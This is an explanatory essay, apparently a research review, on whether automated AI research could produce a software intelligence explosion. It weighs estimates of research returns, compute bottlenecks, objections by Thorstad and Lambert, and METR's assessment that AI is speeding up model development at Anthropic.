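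DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, has a fairly similar design to GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Yet at tenfold a year, software would have become about a million times more efficient in that time. Ho suspects that most of the gain came from better training data, and part of the rest from a few methods that save more computing power as training runs get larger. Developers used to train models on largely unfiltered web text. They now filter it heavily, pay experts to write new material and use existing models to generate more.

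Some of these data gains would not help a laboratory move beyond the frontier. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's abilities with 3 percent of its training compute. The apparent thirtyfold gain in efficiency leaves out the compute used to train the larger model, and the most advanced system has no larger model to learn from. Estimates that include distilled models may therefore show how quickly followers can catch up, which is easier than making a better leading model.

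Better data could also mean that the shortcut overstates r. AI companies now spend billions of dollars on data. Cunningham and colleagues counted only staff and computing power as research effort, and treated data as a separate input to AI's capabilities. If spending on data belongs in research effort and grew faster than the rest, total effort grew faster than threefold a year and r was lower. Acceleration would still be possible. AI can already write practice problems in mathematics and programming and check the answers, so data of this kind could become part of the software loop. AI seems less able to supply data that must come from slow experiments or human experts' judgement.

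### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad argues that advocates of an intelligence explosion have never justified the growth it requires. Because the claim is extraordinary, he thinks it deserves a very low probability until somebody produces strong evidence for it. Fast growth often stops. For example, world population had been growing faster and faster when a well-known 1960 model projected that it would become infinite by 2026.

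Bostrom supposed that AI's capabilities had been doubling every 18 months with roughly constant effort, in line with Moore's law and advances in software. If so, improvement had been getting easier, and growth would become hyperbolic once AI did the work itself. Thorstad replied that effort on chips had risen 18-fold, so chips had become harder to improve.

The correction is right, but it weakens Bostrom's argument less than it seems to. In Bostrom's equation, difficulty is the effort needed for a fixed amount of improvement, such as a thousand more transistors. Transistor counts rose about three-million-fold while research effort rose 18-fold, so adding a thousand transistors became much easier. The 18-fold increase was in the effort needed to maintain the same percentage growth. If transistors had been able to do the research, growth would still have been hyperbolic.

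Thorstad is more convincing when he says that transistor counts are a poor measure of intelligence. The number of transistors on a leading chip rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. AI software could follow the same pattern, with efficiency rising far more than ability.

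The loop could still accelerate by adding more AI researchers, but it would be harder to say how much acceleration would lead to far superhuman AI. Steady gains can still add up to a lot. In seven years, language models went from GPT-2, which could barely write coherent text, to the internal OpenAI model that disproved the unit distance conjecture.

Thorstad's most important point is about how long high returns would last. The philosopher David Chalmers had argued that greater intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent machines. His example was the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who was only somewhat more able than an average person but could design a computer. Thorstad replied that this was a single observation from the early days of computing, when easy ideas were plentiful. The estimates of r have a similar weakness, because the measured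 value of 1.4 comes from one decade of image recognition, and a hard takeoff would need returns to stay high through many more doublings. Davidson and Houlden accept that returns will fall, but they guessed the rate of decline in their simulation.

The estimates of r answer Thorstad's general argument from diminishing returns, because they already include diminishing returns and are still often above 1. They are too uncertain to provide the strong evidence he demands that an explosion would happen. But since r could easily be 0.5 or 2, they do not support a very low probability of an explosion either.

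### Whether AI researchers would get the same returns

All these estimates come from research done by people, and AIs doing the same work could do better or worse. Thorstad thinks that replacing people with AI would change little, because the easy discoveries run out whoever is looking for them. But he allows that one source of the growing difficulty might shrink. Human scientists have to learn more and more before they can contribute anything new, and AI is very good at absorbing large amounts of knowledge.

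AI could also have an advantage in recruitment. When a human field grows quickly, many of its new researchers are inexperienced and some may be less talented, whereas copies of an AI researcher are as good as the original. If the quality of human researchers fell as AI research expanded, effective effort grew more slowly than the number of people, and estimates of r from past data are too low. Duplicated work among the copies could have the opposite effect.

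Another problem is that Davidson and Houlden's scenario multiplies the amount of thinking by 900 at once, while the number of people at the leading laboratories has grown two- or threefold a year. Bloom and colleagues pointed out that researchers probably duplicate more work when their numbers jump within a year than when they grow gradually. Cunningham and colleagues consider the shortcut reasonable for the steady progress of the past, but do not expect it to hold if self-improvement disrupts that pattern.

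If AI takes over research gradually, it will use up many of the easier improvements before it can do all of it, and r may have fallen by then. Forethought concluded that an explosion is more likely if full automation comes soon, while more of those improvements remain.

The largest difference may be in hardware. Human researchers made their discoveries while their computing power grew several-fold a year, so we cannot use past data to separate the value of their ideas from the value of the extra experiments they could run. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories could measure the two separately by randomly giving some teams more researchers and others more computing power. This would be expensive, but using AI agents in place of the extra researchers could lower the cost.

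## Computing power, experiments and human steps as bottlenecks

A laboratory with a million AI researchers would still have to test their ideas, and many tests involve training a model, which ties up chips. With a fixed stock of chips, more thinking would produce better ideas and better-planned tests, but it might not allow many more tests. If the number of tests limits progress, the software loop could stall even with a return to research, r, well above 1.

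### How much computing power goes into experiments

AI companies use most of their research computing power for experiments, not for training the models they release. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, with only 9.6 percent going to final training runs. Experiments used more of OpenAI's chips that year than training and serving customers combined, according to Epoch AI. Estimates published in March 2026 put the share for final runs at 12.3 percent for Z.ai and 22.6 percent for MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, but Epoch AI's breakdown does not separate experiments from final runs.

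Heavy spending on experiments shows that they are valuable, but thinking might still replace them. A company that spends well buys chips until another dollar on chips adds as much to research as another dollar on staff. Each input's share of spending then equals its elasticity, the percentage by which research effort rises when that input grows by 1 percent. Ho and Whitfill put computing power's share at about two-thirds, so 1 percent more thinking would add only about a third of 1 percent to research effort.

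AI systems that do research also use chips that could otherwise run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding inside the company had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI did not give the starting share, which may have been tiny.

### How much unlimited thinking could achieve

Spending shares describe small changes, but a takeoff would multiply the amount of thinking by thousands or millions. For changes that large, economists often use a constant-elasticity formula:

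Y = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is experimental compute, and L is the total thinking done by people and AI. Each is set to 1 at its present level. The weight α measures how much experiments matter compared with thinking, and ρ (rho) measures how easily either can replace the other. If ρ is below zero, the two are complements, and no amount of thinking can make up for a fixed supply of experiments.

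Davidson worked through an example in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He gave the two inputs equal weight, set ρ at −0.2 and kept experimental compute at 1, which reduces the formula to

Y = [0.5 + 0.5 × L^(−0.2)]^(−5)

With 100 times as much thinking, L^(−0.2) is 0.40 and progress is 6 times as fast. With a million times as much, L^(−0.2) is 0.06 and progress is 24 times as fast. With infinite thinking, L^(−0.2) is zero and Y is 0.5^(−5), so progress can be at most 32 times as fast.

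The table shows how much faster progress would be for different values of ρ, again with equal weights and fixed experimental compute.

| ρ | 100 times the thinking | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 6 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.15 | 7 | 13 | 46 | 102 |
| −0.1 | 8 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 10 | 32 | 1,000 | no limit |

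According to Davidson, estimates for labour and equipment elsewhere in the economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which gives ceilings between roughly 2 and 100. Researchers at Epoch AI had used −0.4, from a study of American manufacturing, to argue that a software loop would stop before efficiency had risen tenfold.

A bottleneck could barely slow the start of a takeoff and still prevent the rest. Davidson and Houlden's simulation begins with a 900-fold increase in thinking. With ρ at −0.2, that makes progress about ten times as fast, close to the eightfold speed-up they expected. Another thousandfold increase in thinking would then little more than double the speed of progress.

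The ceiling also applies only at today's level of difficulty. Suppose growth slows by 29 percent each time efficiency doubles, as in the earlier example with β at 0.5, and the laboratory has unlimited thinking from the first day. With ρ at −0.2, which gives a ceiling of 32, efficiency rises tenfold in under two months and a hundredfold in about seven. That burst is worth about five years of software progress. A thousandfold gain takes just over two years, by which time progress has slowed to today's pace. With ρ at −0.4, which gives a ceiling of 5.7, even the hundredfold gain takes almost three and a half years, far too slow for a hard takeoff.

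### What AI companies' spending reveals

Evidence from factories may not apply well to AI laboratories. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the relationship in AI research. Their data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 contain 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

The method relies on prices. Computing power has become much cheaper compared with researchers' pay. If computing power and researchers are substitutes, a company will buy so much more computing power that computing's share of spending rises. If they are complements, the company still needs its researchers, and computing's share falls. The *elasticity of substitution* measures this response as the percentage rise in computing power per researcher when pay rises by 1 percent relative to the price of computing. A value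 above 1 means they are substitutes, and a value below 1 means they are complements. In the formula above, the elasticity equals 1 ÷ (1 − ρ).

Whitfill and Wu's basic model gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, so researchers and computing power looked like strong substitutes, with no ceiling on progress. But this model treats a unit of computing power as equally useful whatever the size of the company's models. Researchers often find that small tests mislead them. Epoch AI's Anson Ho reports that Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that look good at small scale and fail at large scale. If small tests are unreliable, experiments have to grow along with the largest models to remain useful.

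Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a version that counts near-frontier experiments, dividing a company's research computing power by the amount it uses for training. In this version, experiments have become more expensive relative to researchers, because training runs grew faster than computing power got cheaper. Yet companies spent a growing share of their money on computing power, as they would if researchers could not do without the experiments. The estimate fell to −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

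Whether a software explosion is possible depends largely on the choice between these models. If thinking and experiments are substitutes, an explosion requires r to be above 1. If the elasticity is exactly 1, r multiplied by thinking's share of research has to be above 1, which means r above 3 with Ho and Whitfill's share of one-third. If thinking and experiments are complements, an explosion is possible only if discoveries make later discoveries easier, and in that case human researchers could have started one without AI.

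There is some evidence for each version. The basic model uses better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer. The near-frontier version makes the very rough assumption that every company's research computing power was always one-third of its training computing power, which keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI in 2024 suggest a research-to-training ratio closer to nine to one, although the definitions may differ. Assuming the wrong ratio would not matter if the true one had stayed the same for a decade, but outsiders don't know whether it did.

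Cunningham and colleagues call these results inconclusive, and more recent theory has not settled the matter. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) models only the computing power that runs AI researchers and leaves experiments to future work.

### Davidson's case for a higher ceiling

Davidson thinks that estimates from other industries overstate the bottleneck. They typically come from cases where the ratio of labour to equipment varied about twofold, so they are weak evidence about the effects of a millionfold increase. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be closer to zero. Charles Jones has suggested that this is because firms need time to invent ways of working that suit a new mix of inputs. Fast AI researchers might reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks.

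These are good reasons to distrust a figure such as −0.4. Davidson's point about quality is a better reason to expect a higher one, because the estimates cover increases in the number of workers, not in their intelligence or speed. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee, and the median answer was six times. If ρ were −0.4, even infinitely many perfect researchers could not achieve that, so either the guess is too high or ρ is closer to zero.

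Experiments may also come to need less computing power. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many tests on models of a given ability. The number of experiments can then grow along with the amount of thinking, so no essential input stays fixed. A sceptic can reply that only near-frontier experiments count, and that a laboratory can't run more of them if it uses its efficiency gains to train more capable models.

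Davidson replies that the world's capacity for near-frontier experiments has fallen over the past ten years without slowing progress. This is useful evidence, but the number of researchers was also growing quickly, which may have made up for the loss. A laboratory could also stop training more capable models for a while and use its efficiency gains to run tests that need less computing power.

Davidson finds the low ceilings implausible. Superintelligent researchers could design better experiments, stop failing ones early, learn more from small models and improve every piece of code. A washing-machine factory has far fewer such opportunities. Progress also does not need every approach to work, because researchers can switch to the one that depends least on computing power. Davidson accepts that a sceptic could still believe in a low ceiling, since his own view rests on judgement and conversations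 with AI researchers.

He settled on a ρ between −0.2 and 0, and gave a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in under a year. Ho, who expects strong bottlenecks, gives a similar outcome about a 15 percent chance, so they disagree mainly about the reasons.

### Experiments that could settle the question

Like Cunningham and colleagues, Ho and Whitfill proposed a trial with randomly chosen computing budgets. They also wanted tests of how well improvements in small models carry over to large ones. As a cheaper substitute for a trial, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues were still asking laboratories for this kind of data.

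A small test of AI agents suggests that computing power is not the main limit. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) had OpenAI's coding agent Codex repeat eight research tasks on much faster chips, three times each. An automated reviewer's average score for the resulting papers fell from 4.51 to 4.26, and the study concluded that the agent's weakness was in designing experiments. But this shows only that an agent that designs experiments poorly gains little from faster chips. A takeoff would involve AI researchers that are very good at designing experiments, and they might quickly use up the available computing power.

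### Improvements that need larger training runs

Even if researchers could test every idea with little computing power, the best ideas might need more of it to produce gains. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to identify the inventions responsible.

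They began by removing modern features from a small language model, one at a time and then together. Most features improved efficiency less than twofold. The separate gains multiplied to 21.7-fold, but the measured total was only 7.9-fold because the improvements overlapped. Adding outside estimates for changes they did not test still left the total under 100-fold.

They then compared two network designs at different sizes. The LSTM, the older design, reads text one word at a time, while the transformer, introduced in 2017, can process a whole passage at once. The transformer's advantage grew as the training runs got larger. It needed about 8 times less computing power than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a better one.

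Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to the scale of notable models in 2023. They could then account for a 3,360-fold gain, which breaks down roughly as follows:

| Change | Gain in efficiency by 2023 |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 times |
| A better balance between model size and amount of training text | 3.7 times |
| Everything else they included | 2.6 times |

The new design and the better balance, which both help more in larger training runs, together account for 88 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Much of the apparently steady progress may therefore have come from companies using a few inventions at ever larger scales. Recent transformers have become about 63 percent more efficient each year relative to an LSTM, but their advantage over a basic transformer has stayed constant at twofold.

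This is a problem for a feedback loop with fixed hardware. If training runs stopped growing, the transformer's advantage would stop growing too, and researchers would have to find new ideas to replace that source of progress. Estimates of r based on past progress would then be too high, because they include gains that came from larger training runs rather than from researchers' work.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case in which

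capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If both are 100, capability is 10,000. Raising A to 1,000 changes nothing, because the training runs are too small to benefit, while doubling both A and T raises capability to 40,000. They offer a reply as well. Researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. With a fixed supply of chips, they would look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do. AI researchers might find many, but people have had less reason to look, so past progress says little about how many exist.

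The experiments were small. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and reaching 2023 levels meant extrapolating the LSTM results across about five orders of magnitude of computing power. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had also looked for this effect in data on published models and judged it negligible, although its statistical method might have missed it.

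Gundlach and colleagues did not cover reasoning models or other advances since 2023, and they ran no experiments on training data. Ho pointed out in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and he thought better data was an easier explanation for this. A laboratory might therefore keep improving its models on fixed hardware by building better training tasks, though these tasks could also work best in large models.

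### Steps that take time

More chips would not remove every delay. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that training a leading model can take three months or more. Epoch AI reports that training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020 and expects them to reach about nine months by around 2027. Beyond that length, a company would usually do better to start later with improved chips and methods.

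A takeoff would shorten that limit. If software improved tenfold in three months, a model trained over those months would be out of date by the end. A laboratory could use the same gain to train an equally capable model in nine days, or a better one in three months. It could also keep training an existing model, which takes less time than starting again. Chan and colleagues do not know how far these methods can go. If they work well, rounds of improvement could take weeks, which is short enough for a hard takeoff if each round brings a large gain.

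Collecting data from the physical world may be harder to speed up. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. AI can produce its own practice data for mathematics and programming, and for AI research, where an agent can change some code and measure the result. In biology, though, getting an answer may require observing how cells grow over several weeks.

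The software loop needs only the skills that improve AI. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate narrow capabilities, which help to find better algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Progress in narrow capabilities could accelerate while progress in broad ones barely changed pace. AI might then become far better than people at mathematics and programming but only somewhat better at laboratory science, which would be a hard takeoff in only some fields.

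Waiting for human judgement is a different kind of delay, because laboratories could choose to remove it. Chan and colleagues note that AI can sometimes predict better than experts which research ideas will work. But OpenAI's GPT-6 failed some research debugging tasks that experienced people could complete in hours or days. A company that let AI choose its projects too early would make decisions faster but lose time pursuing bad ideas. Chan and colleagues found no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

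### Lambert's lossy self-improvement

In *Lossy self-improvement*, a 2026 article in his AI newsletter Interconnects, Nathan Lambert combines several of these obstacles into a broader argument. He argues that a fast takeoff requires a closed loop that amplifies itself and keeps running without losing efficiency. Lambert accepts that AI is becoming central to AI research, but he expects friction to use up much of each gain, so that progress over the next few years looks closer to linear than exponential.

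Part of the friction arises because agents can improve a single score, such as a model's error on a test, but a leading model has to be good at many things at once. Lambert says that more than 90 percent of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in gaining the last 1 to 3 percent of performance, especially without damaging other abilities. During his doctorate, many people expected automated methods to take over the design of networks, but those methods never changed how he worked.

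More agents may not help much either. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents working on different tasks, but few people can make good use of 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Lambert expects AI managers to have the same problem, because copies of similar models tend to propose similar solutions. Internal politics is another obstacle, since managers who let agents spend less than a million dollars a day on small improvements are unlikely to give them complete control of research computing worth billions.

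METR's results from the speed contest for training a small language model give Lambert some support. Cunningham and colleagues report that agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1 percent of extra speed, and their returns diminished much more slowly. The agents' results came from a single run, and a better model might get further before its gains levelled off.

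Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, give the most complete reply. They accept that these frictions exist but argue that a growing AI workforce could outweigh them. Once AI could do all the research, even the current pace of efficiency gains would expand that workforce 100-fold within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. There are also possible ways round each friction, such as learning more from small experiments or training the same model repeatedly.

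One of their supporting arguments is weak. They point out that progress would probably slow dramatically if laboratories had a tenth as many researchers, and suggest that having many more could speed it up substantially. But the same slowdown would occur even if a tight bottleneck prevented the speed-up. In the constant-elasticity formula with ρ at −1, removing nine-tenths of the thinking cuts progress by 82 percent, while unlimited extra thinking only doubles it.

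Their main point is stronger, because a loop can lose some of its gains and still accelerate. In Burtsev's terms, friction reduces the share of each gain that reaches the next system, but improvements still amplify one another as long as the reproduction number stays above 1. Lambert gives good reasons to expect losses, but his conclusion requires losses large enough to push that number below 1, and he does not estimate their size.

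## How much AI speeds up AI research today

Lambert and his critics disagree about how much of each gain carries through to the next model. Evidence from inside the laboratories, especially Anthropic, now allows rough estimates. Anthropic's engineers produce eight times as much code as they did in 2024. Its staff have said that AI makes them four or even twelve times as productive, and an outside evaluator estimates that its models are improving about twice as fast as before. The figures differ so much mainly because they measure different things.

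### Code, uplift, research effort and capability

AI's help has to pass through several stages before it makes the next model better:

- Code is the amount of software that engineers write. It is easy to count, but it is only part of research.
- Uplift is the factor by which AI tools raise a researcher's output. It is usually smaller than the rise in code, because researchers also plan experiments, interpret results and talk to each other.
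- Research effort combines the researchers' work with the computing power they use for experiments. If the computing power stays the same, research effort rises by less than uplift.
- Capability is how good the resulting models are. A common measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that combines many benchmarks. Capability also depends on how much computing power the company uses for training, which AI tools do not directly change.

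A large change in code can therefore produce only a small change in capability, and even that small change can be a sign of a very large uplift.

### What eight times as much code is worth

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reported the eightfold figure in Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* (2026). It compares the code that a typical engineer merged (added to the company's shared software) per day in the second quarter of 2026 with the amount in 2024. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Anthropic's model Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026 as models worked on their own for longer. By August, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its production software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic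 warned that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out what the figure implies for researchers' output. Kwa assumed that researchers spent half their time coding before AI and that AI helps with nothing else. In the simplest model,

uplift = (rise in code)^(share of time spent coding) = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

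This model assumes that researchers still spend half their time coding. They might now spend less, because other work has become the bottleneck, or more, because coding has become so productive. The table shows that changing this share hardly affects the answer. If researchers produce eight times as much code in less time, AI must have increased the code they write per hour more than eightfold.

| How easily code can replace other research work (elasticity of substitution) | Speed-up of each hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
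|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 3 (substitutes) | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The quality of the new code matters more. AI may use more lines to do the same job. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code for each task when they could use AI. Adjusting for a middle value of 1.83, Anthropic's real increase in code would be 4.4-fold. If AI also helped less with the most important code, uplift would be about 2. Engineers also use AI to write programs they would never have written by hand, such as one that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on one another, and these may add little to research.

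Kwa thought wordier code explained only part of the increase. Code per person was 2.5 times its old level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second, but the newer models did not seem much wordier than the older ones. Kwa estimated an uplift of about 2.5 from coding alone, though some colleagues at METR disagreed. If AI also made the rest of a researcher's work 30 percent faster, the uplift would be 3.2 in the simplest model.

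### What researchers say about their own output

Surveys give a wider range. In a survey by METR (2026), technical workers said that AI had multiplied the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. They also said that it made them three times as fast, but METR expects speed to overstate value. When METR asked the same question about different dates, the answers were 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and a forecast of 2.5 times for March 2027. The respondents therefore expected further gains but no acceleration, with growth slowing from about 50 percent in the first year to 25 percent in the next.

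Anthropic's employees reported much more, with a median answer in March 2026 of a fourfold increase in output. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, explained that, taken literally, this would mean Anthropic would be just as happy with no AI help if each technical employee could do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. Redwood considered an uplift that large very unlikely. METR (2026) had also criticized a survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size and for the detail and framing of its questions.

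The early-2025 trial is still a good reason to be wary of self-reported uplift, including the informal claims of a twelvefold uplift that Anthropic's staff were making by November 2026. Experienced developers in the trial thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. The result is out of date as a measure of AI tools, but METR could not run another trial of this kind because developers had become so reluctant to work without AI.

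### From uplift to better models

Even an accurate figure for uplift would not show how much faster research was going, because researchers also need computing power. Kwa used a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

research speed-up = (labour speed-up)^0.55 × (increase in computing power)^0.45

With computing power fixed, an uplift of 2.8 makes research about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the speed of research takes an uplift of 3.5. The formula also gives reason to doubt the employees' answers, because a fourfold uplift would make research 2.1 times as fast, and Anthropic said in April 2026 that AI was "well short of" doubling its overall pace of progress. The employees' answers and Anthropic's statement could both be true if computing power matters more than Greenblatt assumed. If labour accounts for only a third of research effort, as Ho and Whitfill estimated, a fourfold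 uplift makes research 1.6 times as fast.

Kwa estimated that computing power has also been growing threefold a year, which by the same formula raises research effort 1.6-fold. One year's new chips would therefore add almost as much to Anthropic's research effort as all the coding help its researchers had received from AI by mid-2026. This means a laboratory's research can speed up without a strong feedback loop from AI.

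OpenAI's hundredfold increase in the share of research computing used for coding is similarly ambiguous. It suggests that the company thinks coding agents are worth taking computing power away from other research, but it doesn't measure how much the agents produce.

The last step is to estimate how research effort affects capability. Davidson and Houlden assumed that software and computing power each contribute half of AI progress. If software improves 1.8 times as fast and training compute grows at its usual rate, capability improves 0.5 × 1.8 + 0.5 = 1.4 times as fast. The table shows all the steps applied to Anthropic's eightfold increase in code.

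| Quantity | Increase due to AI | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Code per engineer | 8 times | New code is as useful as old code |
| Uplift | 2.8 times | Coding took half of researchers' time |
| Research effort | 1.8 times | Computing power for experiments is fixed |
| Pace of capability gains | 1.4 times | Software contributes half of progress |

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR measured capability instead. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, it had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company for eleven weeks between August and October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic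 was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, the company made almost two years' worth of its earlier progress in one year. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Adding recent models that Anthropic used only internally raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

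When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. One explanation METR offered is that Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the acceleration. The other is that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, in which case 1.4 could be misleading.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current speed-up, although other factors had probably contributed to the initial rise in late 2025. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) therefore calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Applying the same 80 percent to the estimate of 1.4 gives about 1.3.

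Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is evidence against the tightest limits on experiments, but METR did not find a closed loop, since AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Researchers at Anthropic described only "signs of life" that it might do so soon.

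Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which would help most in judging whether a hard takeoff is possible. METR added that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

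Other documents support a figure near two. Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two, though the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July.

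An acceleration of this size would far exceed what most forecasters expected. In August 2025, the median forecast that growth in effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029 was 20 percent among experts and 8 percent among specialist forecasters. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. After METR's assessment, Lifland and colleagues, whose group wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, all forecast that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027. The one who had expected it earliest had previously given it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

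### How large an uplift the assessment implies

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the uplift behind METR's result must be very large. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. The argument follows the earlier steps in reverse:

1. If training compute grows at its old rate, capability can improve twice as fast only if software improves about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times, because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
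2. If labour and experiments matter equally, software progress rises with the square root of labour. The uplift therefore has to be the square of 2 to 3, or about 4 to 9.
3. Faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. By November 2026 it might need to be about 10.

This is close to the twelvefold uplift that Anthropic's staff report, but far above Kwa's 2.5. Part of the gap may be real, since Kwa used code from the spring, when uplift may have been lower, and left out help with other tasks. But most of the gap disappears if the true acceleration is 1.4 instead of 1.9. If AI caused 80 percent of the acceleration and software contributes half of progress, an acceleration of 1.9 requires an uplift of about 6, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find, while an acceleration of 1.4 requires only 2.7. That 2.7 almost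 exactly matches the uplift Kwa estimates from code with the simplest model. The match could be a coincidence, but it shows that a modest uplift is compatible with a measurable acceleration.

The capability scores may also be a poor measure of the hardest parts of research. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's tests and added longer and more open-ended tasks (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, describes continued exponential gains on tasks that a computer can check. Models were weaker on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical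 arguments.

Anthropic has more encouraging evidence about research judgement. Favaro and Clark compared Claude's decisions in AI research with those of human researchers. Claude did better 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025. But choosing well between next steps may be easier than designing a useful test from scratch. If people still have to do the most open-ended work, AI could keep raising benchmark scores quickly while its effect on research levels off.

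### The 15 percent threshold

A doubling of the pace would be important, but a loop can speed up research without being strong enough to sustain the acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate how close the loop is to that point. They rearranged their condition for self-sustaining acceleration into three factors:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

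They set the return to research, r, at their own estimate of 1. For the effect of efficiency on capability they used the historical relationship between training compute and ECI scores. It implies that one more ECI point takes about 15 percent more algorithmic efficiency. With r at 1, a 15 percent gain in efficiency means that researchers must put in 15 percent more effort to keep improving at the same rate. The loop therefore sustains itself if each ECI point adds more than about 15 percent to research effort:

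1 ÷ (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

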